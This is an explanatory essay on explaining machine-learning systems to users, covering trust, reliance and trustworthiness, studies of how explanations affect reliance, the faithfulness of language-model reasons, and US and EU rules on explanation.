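# Explaining machine-learning systems to their users: trust, reliance and trustworthiness

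## Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and explanation: the basic terms

Machine-learning systems derive their rules from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use them to score loan applicants, courts in some places use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and language models answer questions. Many of these systems now give a reason along with the answer. Suppose a person asks a language model whether two medicines are safe together, and it answers "yes" and adds three fluent sentences about how the liver breaks them down. She cannot see how the system arrived at its answer, and she probably knows too little pharmacology to check the explanation, but she still has to decide whether to act on the answer.

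The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions (Peters and Visser, 2023, *The Importance of Distrust in AI*). The research field of explainable AI develops methods for providing this information. The usual hope is that people who see a system's reasons will follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

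Whether explanations have this effect is disputed, and loose use of the word "trust" makes the dispute harder to follow. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, read 172 papers that discuss trust in AI in some detail. Of these, 108 discussed transparency and explainability. Accountability came next, tied with reliability and safety at 23 papers each. Many of the papers assumed that explanations "build trust" but offered little evidence for it. Many also used "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably.

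### An attitude, a property and a behaviour

Trust is an attitude, the willingness to depend on a system when a mistake would have bad consequences. The definition includes the consequences because, as Jacovi, Miller and colleagues argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), trust exists only where a person perceives a risk. A loan officer who acts on a credit score knows that the applicant may default. Someone who watches a program correctly answer a quiz question she already knows the answer to would lose nothing if it were wrong, so we learn very little by asking how much she trusts it. Jacovi and colleagues reviewed seven datasets that researchers commonly use to study explanations of language-processing systems, and judged that only two or three involved enough effort and high enough stakes for the question of trust to be meaningful.

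People also trust a system to do a particular thing, which Jacovi and colleagues call a contract. They insist that anyone who discusses trust in AI should state the contract. A medical tool may deserve trust on medical questions but not on legal ones.

A system is trustworthy if it does what people depend on it to do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone believes that it does. The conditions matter because a model that sorts medical samples can perform very well on samples like those in its training data and poorly on samples with unusual features. Engineers often prepare a safety case for a safety-critical system, which is one whose failure can kill, injure or do other serious harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It concerns the system's trustworthiness, so users' feelings are relevant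 only to the extent that they change what users do.

Some writers object that nobody can really trust a machine, because a machine cannot betray anyone, and that "reliance" is the proper word. Duenser and Douglas reply that trust in technology covers both the equipment and the people who supply it. A user may rely on a program while distrusting the company behind it.

Reliance here means behaviour: following the system's advice or using its output. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automatic equipment, describes trust as part of a sequence in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Often circumstances prevent people from acting as they intend. An operator who trusts a controller may have no time to switch it on, and an employer may require a clerk to use a program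 she distrusts. Researchers therefore cannot reliably infer reliance from a questionnaire about trust, or what people thought from a log of what they did.

### The four combinations

A person can trust a system or not, and the system can be trustworthy or not. All four combinations occur in daily life.

Users can trust a system that is untrustworthy, or fail to trust one that is trustworthy. A commuter follows a navigation app that maps her city accurately, and arrives on time. She trusts the app, and it is trustworthy. A student copies references from a chatbot into an essay without opening any of them, and two of the works do not exist. He trusted a system that was untrustworthy for that job. A driver ignores a parking sensor that has been right for years, reverses by eye and hits a bollard. The sensor was trustworthy, but he did not trust it. Someone with a headache consults a symptom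 checker that lists a brain tumour for most headaches, and closes the page because she rightly does not trust it.

The student and the driver made the mistakes that explanations are supposed to prevent, but the person with the headache did not. In line with this, Jacovi and colleagues hold that the developer of an incapable system should want users to distrust it.

Most machine-learning systems don't fit this scheme well, though, because they are right in most cases and wrong in some, so users need to judge each answer individually. Appropriate reliance means following the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice.

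### From misuse to warranted trust

Much of this vocabulary predates today's AI and comes from the study of automation in cockpits and control rooms. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished three ways people go wrong with automation: misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead operators to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. One such bias is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people who work with it, who may then misuse or disuse the equipment as a result.

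They found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse. When faults are rare, even an alarm with low error rates can be false most of the times it sounds. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs in one flight out of 1,000, and an alarm detects it every time but also sounds on 1% of the flights without a fault. Over 1,000 flights the crew will hear about eleven alarms, ten of them false. A designer looking only at the two error rates would think the alarm excellent, but a crew that hears mostly false alarms can sensibly learn to ignore them, and will then eventually ignore a real fault.

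Lee and See asked how trust contributes to both overreliance on automation and rejection of useful automation. Pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits.

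Their remedy is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is. Trust above that level, called overtrust, leads to misuse, and trust below it leads to disuse. They also require trust to have good resolution and to be specific. Trust has good resolution when differences in capability produce matching differences in trust, so that people trust a much worse system noticeably less. Trust is specific when it follows the capability of a particular function, or of the system at a particular moment, rather than a general impression.

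These refinements matter because a user's trust can match a system's overall reliability without helping her decide which answers to accept. If she learns that the system is right 80% of the time and has 80% confidence in each answer, her trust is perfectly calibrated overall, but she still can't tell which 20% of the answers to reject.

Lee and See also distinguish three kinds of information on which people base their trust. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably, process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it. An explanation of a single answer mostly supplies information about process. According to them, operators tend to trust equipment when they can understand how it works and its methods seem suited to the task. But an operator can find a procedure sensible and still be mistaken about the results.

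Jacovi and colleagues define trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. They give the example of a program with an attractive interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so a user who trusts the program will often be right. But if she trusts it because of the interface, her trust is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the model got worse. The definition suggests a test in which researchers measure trust, change the system's actual trustworthiness (for example, by handicapping the model or replacing it with one that is always right), and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

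A person can therefore trust a trustworthy system for a bad reason and come to no harm. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) distinguishes warranted from appropriate trust: most warranted trust should be appropriate, but some appropriate trust is unwarranted. Such trust is fragile because nothing will correct it if the system deteriorates.

Warranted trust has two possible sources, which Jacovi and colleagues compare to two ways of trusting a doctor. A patient may trust her because she cites respectable studies (intrinsic trust) or because she has a long record of correct diagnoses (extrinsic trust). Intrinsic trust in a system requires that the user understand its true reasoning and that this reasoning match the user's existing beliefs about good reasoning. A layperson may have no such beliefs about an expert task, and then even a very simple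 model whose workings are fully visible will give no grounds for intrinsic trust. Extrinsic trust doesn't require an explanation of the workings, but it does require tests that resemble the cases the system will handle in use.

### One hundred cases

An invented example shows that trust and good decisions do not always occur together. A system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user sees each answer and makes the final decision. Because there are only two options, a user who rejects a wrong answer always chooses the right one.

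At first she sees the system's output without any explanation, a condition that experimenters use for comparison, called "advice alone" here. She follows 76 of the 80 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. After the system's makers add explanations, she follows 79 of the right answers and 19 of the wrong ones. Another user comes much closer to appropriate reliance, following 78 of the right answers and only 10 of the wrong ones.

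| | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Agreement with the system | Correct decisions | System errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 76 | 16 | 92 | 80 | 4 |
| With explanations | 79 | 19 | 98 | 80 | 1 |
| More appropriate reliance | 78 | 10 | 88 | 88 | 10 |

The explanations raised the first user's agreement with the system from 92 cases to 98. Her score stayed at 80, the same as if she had approved every answer unread, but she rejected one right answer instead of four and accepted 19 wrong ones instead of 16. That change is for the worse if the system is checking for tumours or faulty brakes and its wrong answers are the ones that miss them. The other user agreed with the system less often than she had at the start and made eight more correct decisions.

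Let *r* be the number of right answers that a user follows and *w* the number of wrong ones. She agrees with the system *r* + *w* times and makes *r* + (20 − *w*) correct decisions, because rejecting any of the 20 wrong answers is also correct. More agreement therefore improves her decisions only when the additional answers she follows include more right ones than wrong ones. In the example, she followed three more of each, so her number of correct decisions did not change.

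The same formula shows why trying to raise trust can be reasonable. A suspicious user who follows 50 of the system's 80 right answers and 10 of its 20 wrong ones decides 60 cases correctly. If explanations lead her to follow 70 right answers and 14 wrong ones, she decides 76 correctly, even though she follows more wrong answers than before. When people reject good advice out of hand, almost anything that makes them more willing to follow it will help. But a user who follows every answer only matches the system's own score of 80. To score higher, she has to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

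Trust and decision quality therefore need separate measurements. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed this problem in published experiments. From 729 search results, they kept 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively and excluded several that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI, or how often people switched their answers. They note that agreement also doesn't distinguish people whom the advice persuaded from people who would have given the same answer anyway. In 20 of the 22 studies, participants made their decisions in several steps, which can separate the two groups by recording what each person thought before the advice appeared.

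### Kinds of explanation

An explanation, in the broad sense, is any account of how a system works or why it gave an output, given to a user in words, pictures or examples. Five kinds are common in research and products. A customer of a bank that uses a program to advise it on loans might read the following.

- A general description of the system: "This program scores applicants on income, debts and missed payments, using the records of earlier loans."
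- Influential features: "Your two missed payments last year lowered your score the most."
- Similar examples: "Here are three earlier applicants with records like yours, none of whom repaid on time."
- What would have changed the result: "With one missed payment fewer, you would have received the loan."
- A language model's written reasons: "The applicant has a steady job, but her recent missed payments suggest that she is already stretched, so a refusal is prudent."

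The methods behind these sentences differ a good deal, and the textbook chapter *Explainability* (2024) explains most of them. A model's general behaviour is easiest to describe when the model is small. One scorecard for predicting whether a released prisoner will be arrested again uses only the person's age, the number of earlier arrests and whether one of them was for a minor offence, so a judge can read all of it. For a large model, developers can shuffle the values of one feature across all the records and measure how much accuracy drops. A large drop suggests that the model depends heavily on that feature.

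A method called LIME finds the influential features in a single case by feeding the model many altered versions of the input. It then fits a simple formula to the outputs, counting versions closer to the original more heavily, and the weights in that formula are the explanation. SHAP, which has largely replaced LIME, gives each feature its average contribution across all possible combinations of features, using a rule from game theory for dividing a reward fairly among players. For images, the result is usually a heat map over the pixels.

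Similar examples come most naturally from models that work by comparison, since these models base each prediction on the cases nearest to the new one. The fourth kind is the counterfactual explanation. A program searches for the smallest change to the input that would change the model's output. There are usually several such explanations, all true at once. For example, a defendant might have received a lower risk score with one fewer arrest, or if they had been 15 years older. Someone therefore has to choose which explanation the user will see.

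Written reasons are the most readable of the five kinds of explanation. But a language model generates them the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that they describe how the model reached its answer.

### Faithful explanations and arguments for the answer

A faithful explanation correctly describes what made the system produce its output. It differs from an argument that the output is correct, even when the two read alike. *Explainability* illustrates the difference with a judge's written ruling, which shows how the decision fits the law and earlier cases so that others can review it. But the judge writes the ruling after deciding, and probably couldn't reconstruct exactly how she weighed each piece of information. Someone else could write a respectable justification of the opposite decision from the same facts.

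Statistical explanations can be unfaithful too. One way to explain a closed commercial model is to train a simple model to imitate its outputs and then inspect the simple model. This could be done with COMPAS, a proprietary program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The simple model might use a defendant's sex even if COMPAS does not, because sex correlates with other facts about the person. This could happen even if the two models' scores matched closely.

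Whether an explanation is faithful is independent of whether the answer is correct. Suppose an image classifier labels a dog as a cow, and a heat map accurately shows that it relied on the meadow in the background. The explanation is faithful although the answer is wrong, and it shows the user why to reject the answer. Suppose instead that a language model answers a question about medicines correctly and adds sound pharmacology that had no part in producing the answer. That explanation is unfaithful, but a pharmacist can still check each claim and accept the answer on that basis. A patient who cannot check the claims has less reason to accept it, because a wrong answer could have come with an equally fluent argument.

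A faithful explanation is evidence about the system, so it helps the reader judge whether the system deserves trust in the next case, whereas an argument helps the reader judge the current answer, to the extent that they can test the argument. The intrinsic trust that Jacovi and colleagues describe requires a faithful explanation because it depends on the user understanding the model's true reasoning. Even a careful reader can seldom tell from the text which kind of explanation they have, so someone has to test the system to find out.

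## The view that explanations help users judge when to rely on a system

Many designers, researchers and lawmakers think that people who can see a system's reasons will make better use of its answers. *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of a guide for designers of AI products by Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR), argues that users shouldn't trust such products completely, because the products work with probabilities. Explanations should let a user "know when to trust the system's predictions and when to apply their own judgement". In one of the chapter's examples, a running app suggests a route after dark. A note that the app has no data on street lights is more useful to the runner than a warning to be careful, which tells her nothing new. She learns what the app has overlooked, and she may know which streets are lit.

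*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, gives a medical example. A program predicts that a patient has the flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can compare the list with what she knows about flu and then accept or reject the prediction. Ribeiro and his colleagues think explanations will help people use machine learning effectively "if the explanations are faithful and intelligible". The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) similarly says that explanations serve safety by "allowing experts to verify the reasonableness of a recommendation before enacting it".

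Supporters of explanations usually also want people to use these systems. Ribeiro and colleagues worry that users who don't trust a model won't use it, and the Google group calls explanations critical for building trust. But their argument doesn't depend on explanations increasing trust, because an explanation also helps a doctor when it leads her to reject a bad prediction.

### How a flawed explanation can give away a wrong answer

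An explanation can help a user judge a particular answer only if explanations of wrong answers tend to differ from explanations of right ones and the user can see the difference. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) describes how this might happen in a skin clinic. A dermatologist and a program disagree about whether a lesion is cancer. The program is more accurate on average than doctors with her experience, so she hesitates to overrule it. But a heat map shows that the pixels that contributed most to its answer lie far from the lesion. Those pixels are very unlikely to be related to the disease, so she follows her own judgement.

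To illustrate how much a user could gain from explanations, suppose the program answers 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 80 right. Suppose also that a visible flaw, such as a heat map that highlights healthy skin, appears in 40% of explanations of wrong answers and 5% of explanations of right ones.

| | Visible flaw | No visible flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 8 | 12 | 20 |
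| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Before she reads the explanation, the chance that an answer is right is 80%. If she sees a flaw, it falls to 4 in 12, or one third. If she sees none, it rises to 76 in 88, or about 86%. She should reverse the program's answer whenever she sees a flaw. This makes 4 right answers wrong and 8 wrong answers right, which raises her accuracy from 80% to 84%. She still accepts the other 12 wrong answers because she sees no flaw in their explanations.

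The gain depends on how accurate the program is. Let *a* be the share of its answers that are right, *f* the share of right answers with a flawed explanation, and *g* the share of wrong answers with a flawed explanation. Reversing the answers that have flawed explanations helps only if (1 − *a*) × *g* is greater than *a* × *f*, or equivalently if *g*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). For a program that is right 80% of the time, flaws must be more than 4 times as common in explanations of wrong answers as in explanations of right ones. In the example they are 8 times as common.

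The more accurate a program is, the more strongly a flaw in its explanation must indicate an error before a user should overrule it. For a program that is right 95% of the time, flaws would have to be more than 19 times as common in explanations of wrong answers as in explanations of right ones. If the flaw rates stayed at 40% for wrong answers and 5% for right ones, an answer with a flawed explanation would still be right about 70% of the time, and a doctor who reversed all such answers would lower her accuracy from 95% to about 92%.

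Instead of reversing the less accurate program's answers, she could order a biopsy for the 12 patients whose explanations looked wrong. If the biopsies were always correct, she would get 88 cases right and order 12 biopsies rather than 100. This also works when there are more than two possible answers, so that rejecting one doesn't reveal the right one. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how burdensome a check is.

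Ferrario and Loi think the heat map gives the patient, not the dermatologist, a better reason to trust. They define trust as reliance with little or no monitoring, and a doctor who studies heat maps is monitoring the program. In their view, tests of the program's accuracy, rather than explanations, justify relying on it without monitoring. The explanation makes the doctor and the program more reliable as a pair, and the patient benefits because her doctor does not trust the program completely.

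### Judging a model by its explanations

In an early and still often cited experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier. They used 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

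They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The researchers then showed them the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the parts of each image that had most influenced the prediction. After that, only 3 students trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow.

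That is a large change, but the experiment had no control group. Some students might have thought of the snow because they saw the same pictures and answered the same questions twice. Since everyone judged a bad classifier, we also can't tell whether the explanations would have lowered trust in a good one.

The students were also judging the model as a whole. The classifier relied on snow even when it labelled wolves correctly, so the students could tell from a highlighted patch of snow that the model was bad, but not which of its answers were wrong. In terms of the calculation above, the flaw was also common in explanations of right answers.

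In another experiment, the researchers asked people without expertise in machine learning to choose between two text classifiers. Both had learned from online newsgroup posts to sort documents into those about Christianity and those about atheism. One scored 94.0% on posts held back for testing but only 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects. Much of its score on the posts came from accidental patterns in the data. For instance, the word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The researchers had trained the other classifier after removing many such words by hand, and it scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages.

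The worse classifier had better test scores, so anyone who relied on them would have picked it. The researchers recruited people online who had a basic knowledge of religion and showed them a few documents with the most influential words highlighted. These participants were good at picking the better classifier. In a follow-up, similar participants marked words that the worse classifier should ignore. After three rounds of about four minutes each, that classifier did much better on the web pages.

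These experiments make a good case for using explanations to inspect models. The participants noticed that a model had learned the wrong thing, which was not apparent from its test score, because they knew that a word in a message header has nothing to do with religion. But they were deciding whether to adopt or repair a model, whereas a person who uses a system every day mostly has to decide whether to accept a particular answer.

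### Understanding an app and choosing an answer

A user's idea of how a system works, which psychologists call a mental model, can also affect how she uses its answers. If a weather app forecasts a low of 2°C, someone with a delicate plant on the balcony should want to know whether the forecast is usually accurate to within one degree or within four.

Hein, Ullrich and colleagues (2025), in *What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate?*, tested whether explanations improve this kind of understanding. They asked 293 people to imagine using two apps. One was a weather app that would help them decide whether a friend's lemon tree could stay outside overnight, and the other was a sleep app that advised them to get up half an hour earlier. The researchers randomly assigned 119 participants to get a short written explanation of each app's output, 112 to get a graph designed to hold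 the same information, and 62 to get neither. For each app, participants then chose which of four descriptions best matched how it worked.

The average score was 0.72. The group with written explanations scored 0.24 higher than the group without explanations and 0.13 higher than the group with graphs. The difference between the group with graphs and the group without explanations was not statistically significant. Participants also found the text more satisfying than the graphs, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

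The result supports laws and guidelines that ask for explanations in words, but it gives only limited support to the claim that explanations help users judge when to rely on a system. The test may partly have measured whether participants had read a couple of sentences about what it asked. Most participants were students. None had to act on a forecast, so the experiment can't show whether better understanding would have led to better decisions. Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. How well they felt they understood an app correlated only weakly (0.13) with their test scores, and those who had seen no explanation felt they understood about as well as those who had.

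In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised trivia tournaments and observed the decisions of 23 experienced players, who formed teams with AI systems built on language models. In one part of the game, the human players first agreed on an answer by themselves. They then saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and settled on a final answer.

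The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, whereas a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. Explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question were associated with a 12% increase in appropriate switching, in which players gave up a wrong answer for a right one. In one round, one AI teammate agreed with the players' answer and reported 95% confidence, while the other proposed a different answer with 80% confidence. The players read both explanations, preferred the one that cited the text of the question, and switched to that teammate's answer, which was correct.

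The researchers also compared which features of explanations were associated with correct AI answers and which were associated with players' choices. Coherent reasoning was a good sign of a correct answer, but players responded more to surface features, such as quotation marks and words repeated from the question. Whether the explanation rested on evidence from the question was the only leading feature common to both. It therefore met both conditions for a useful explanation, since it differed between right and wrong answers and players responded to it.

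Gor and colleagues caution that they can't establish cause and effect. Systems that cited clues may have been better overall, or may have cited them on easier questions. Every AI answer came with an explanation, so the study had no comparison group that received advice alone. When teams revised their answers, they mentioned an explanation as the reason in only 4.4% of decisions, against 54.8% for agreement between the AI teammates and 35.0% for their own knowledge. Explanations may have influenced players who didn't mention them, but they were probably not the main reason for the teams' success. The players were also skilled and working on their favourite kind of question. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject will find it harder to tell whether a citation supports the answer.

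### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

People may also be owed an explanation for reasons unrelated to how well they use a system. Often someone else, such as a bank or a welfare office, uses the system to make decisions that affect them.

One such reason is that people need to be able to contest decisions. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy describes an older client with disabilities who lost home care funded by Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes. The client's lawyer couldn't work out why until a witness at a court hearing said that the state had recently adopted a new algorithm to determine eligibility. In another case, a system denied people benefits because of data-entry errors and other faults, which were discovered only after someone demanded an explanation. Even a very accurate system makes some errors like these, and the person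 affected is often best placed to spot them because she knows, for example, whether she really missed the two payments that lowered her credit score.

An explanation must be faithful to serve this purpose. A well-written argument for refusing the loan would be useless to her if it left out the two payments that had determined the result.

Evidence on whether explanations lead people to challenge decisions is mixed. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, describe two earlier studies. In one, explanations made participants feel better informed but did not prompt them to question the decision-making process overall. In the other, counterfactual explanations revealed inconsistencies in a system, and participants challenged it. Schmude and colleagues also interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation about a model that France's family benefits agency uses to look for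 fraud. The model covers 13 million households, and the agency flags about 100,000 of them a year for detailed investigation. The experts thought that explanations and ways to contest decisions could both give citizens more power, but that neither would be effective if the policy behind the system was flawed.

Another argument appeals to dignity. Anyone who refuses a person a job, a loan or parole should give reasons, because that person can understand them and reply. Refusing without reasons treats the person as a thing to be sorted. This argument applies equally when the decision is correct, so experiments on accuracy can neither refute nor support it. It also gives no grounds for thinking that explanations improve anyone's judgement. By the same argument, it is wrong to invent a justification, because doing so pretends to give the person reasons while withholding the real ones.

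Informed consent is a related reason to give explanations. A patient who agrees to a treatment that a program recommended should know what the treatment is for, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are. She may also want to know that a program was involved and how often it errs. Most of this concerns the treatment and the program's record, so consent may not require explaining how the program reached its recommendation.

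### What lawmakers ask for

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights calls on designers, developers and deployers of automated systems to provide "generally accessible plain language documentation" that describes how the system works overall and what part automation plays. It also says that people should learn how and why a system reached an outcome that affects them, through explanations that are "technically valid, meaningful and useful to you and to any operators".

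The technical notes are stricter and say that an explanation should accurately reflect the factors that led to the decision, and that the organisation should test with users whether they can understand it and act on it. In high-stakes areas such as criminal justice, organisations should use only fully transparent models, whose behaviour someone can explain in advance. Whether developers can write explanations that are both plain and accurate is a separate question.

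The Blueprint never had legal force and, according to its disclaimer, is not US government policy. *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI* reports that the Trump administration took the Blueprint down as soon as it came to office in January 2025, and credits the document with a profound influence on state and local rules. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, a separate document, at the same time. A copy of the Blueprint remains in the Biden White House archive, which labels its pages as historical material "frozen in time". In March 2026 the White House published its own recommendations to Congress, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. Cooley's *White House Releases AI Regulatory Blueprint* (2026) describes the framework as the administration's most concrete statement yet of the federal policy it wants.

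The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is binding law. Its strictest duties concern high-risk systems, which include many systems used in hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery. Three of the Act's articles are relevant to explanations, and each protects different people.

Article 13 requires the developer of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use such a system, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must also give deployers clear instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. Where applicable, the instructions must describe what the system can provide to help explain its output. If a bank uses such a system to assess loans, Article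 13 entitles the bank, but not the applicants, to this information from the developer.

Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people who oversee its use can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output when necessary, and remain aware of automation bias. The article thus assumes that a person with suitable information and tools can recognise when a system has gone wrong.

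Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions the right to obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system in one of the Act's listed areas, except critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Other EU or national law can restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. It mainly serves people who want to contest a decision.

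The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the new law postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems in Chapter III, the chapter that contains Articles 13 and 14. According to the National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, a timeline that SAIG published before the final vote gives 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the final text moved the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028.

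Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it would still apply from the original date of 2 August 2026 if only Chapter III were postponed. But its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain, because the rules that define a high-risk system are in Chapter III. Until the postponed duties apply, a deployer might also owe someone an explanation but have no right to the information from the developer that would help provide it.

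### What would show the view to be right

The arguments from contestation and dignity could justify Article 86 even if explanations never improved decisions. Article 14 depends much more on the claim that people can judge when to rely on a system, and that claim needs evidence about the particular system and its users.

Supporters of this view would have to show that visible flaws are more common in explanations of wrong answers, and that the difference is large enough, given the system's accuracy, for a flaw to be a useful sign of error. Users would also have to notice these flaws during ordinary work and not be persuaded by convincing explanations of wrong answers. To settle the question, researchers would randomly assign people to see the system's advice with or without explanations, then count how many right and wrong answers each group follows. If the group with explanations followed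 just as many wrong answers and no more right ones, the view would be mistaken about reliance in that setting, and the case for explanations there would have to rest on what people are owed.

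## The view that explanations win trust the system has not earned

An explanation can also persuade a user to accept a wrong answer. Critics of explainable AI think this happens often, because people are convinced mainly by features such as an explanation's length and tone, which a system can produce whether it is right or wrong. Explanations would then raise users' trust without helping them judge when the system deserves it.

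In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with almost 50 authors, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should stop trying to explain opaque models to users after the fact and should have qualified experts verify the models' predictions instead. They take user trust to be the field's main aim, following a research programme that DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, launched in 2016. DARPA's wording was more careful, since it wanted users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems (quoted in Atf and Lewis, 2025, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*). So the two sides mostly agree on the goal but disagree about whether explanations serve it.

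### Empty reasons

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested how people respond to a reason that contains no information. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at a university in New York and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

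| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large favour | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when it was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people grant small favours out of habit to anyone who offers a reason, and think about the reason only when agreeing will take some effort.

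The evidence from this famous experiment is thin. The empty reason got only five more people out of 15 to comply, and one of the two experimenters knew the expected result. According to the blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), other works had cited the article 1,514 times, often without scepticism. Follow-up studies cast more doubt on the interpretation than on the numbers. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, used the same set-up and found that compliance depended on which reason people heard, so they were paying some attention. Benassi (1993), in *THE MINDFULNESS OF OSTENSIBLY THOUGHTLESS ACTION*, reproduced the original pattern of compliance but denied that it showed thoughtlessness.

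It matters more here whether an empty reason changes what people do than whether they were thinking. Following a program's advice usually takes less effort than checking it, so everyday software use is probably more like the small favour than the large one.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested this idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They asked 30 people to use a mock-up nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten participants saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw real explanations, which mentioned calories and nutritional values and showed how certain the system was.

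For lunch, the app always recommended a salad. None of the ten people in the group without explanations chose it, and all of them said this was because the mother disliked it. Four people chose it in the group with empty explanations, and four in the group with real ones. On a five-point scale, the median agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 without explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones. On most of the other questions about trust, the empty and real explanations had the same median.

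Eiband and colleagues had ten people in each group and didn't test for statistical significance, and every participant had a background in IT. The empty explanations also had some content. One contained a promise that the recommended meal would give the user the best result because the algorithm had calculated it, and the people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have believed the promise and ignored the reason given for it. Still, Eiband and colleagues are right to advise other researchers to compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the content had any effect.

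Other experiments show that a bad explanation can also discourage people from trusting or following a system. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to decide whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. People who saw an AI's prediction with a bogus explanation, one that was plausible but unfaithful, were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated a system's accuracy in an image-classification task when its explanations made little sense to them.

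So the content of an explanation matters, and the simplest version of the critics' claim, that any explanation wins trust, is too strong. But Nourani and colleagues also found that people's estimates of a system's accuracy depended on how meaningful its explanations seemed, independently of the accuracy they had observed. People will then trust a good system too little if its explanations seem odd, and a poor system too much if its explanations seem sensible.

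### Length and fluency

Language models write long, fluent explanations of almost anything, and readers may take the fluency as a sign of competence. In people it often is, since someone who can talk for five minutes about liver enzymes has probably studied them. The inference is much less safe with a language model, which can write just as fluently about a subject it gets wrong.

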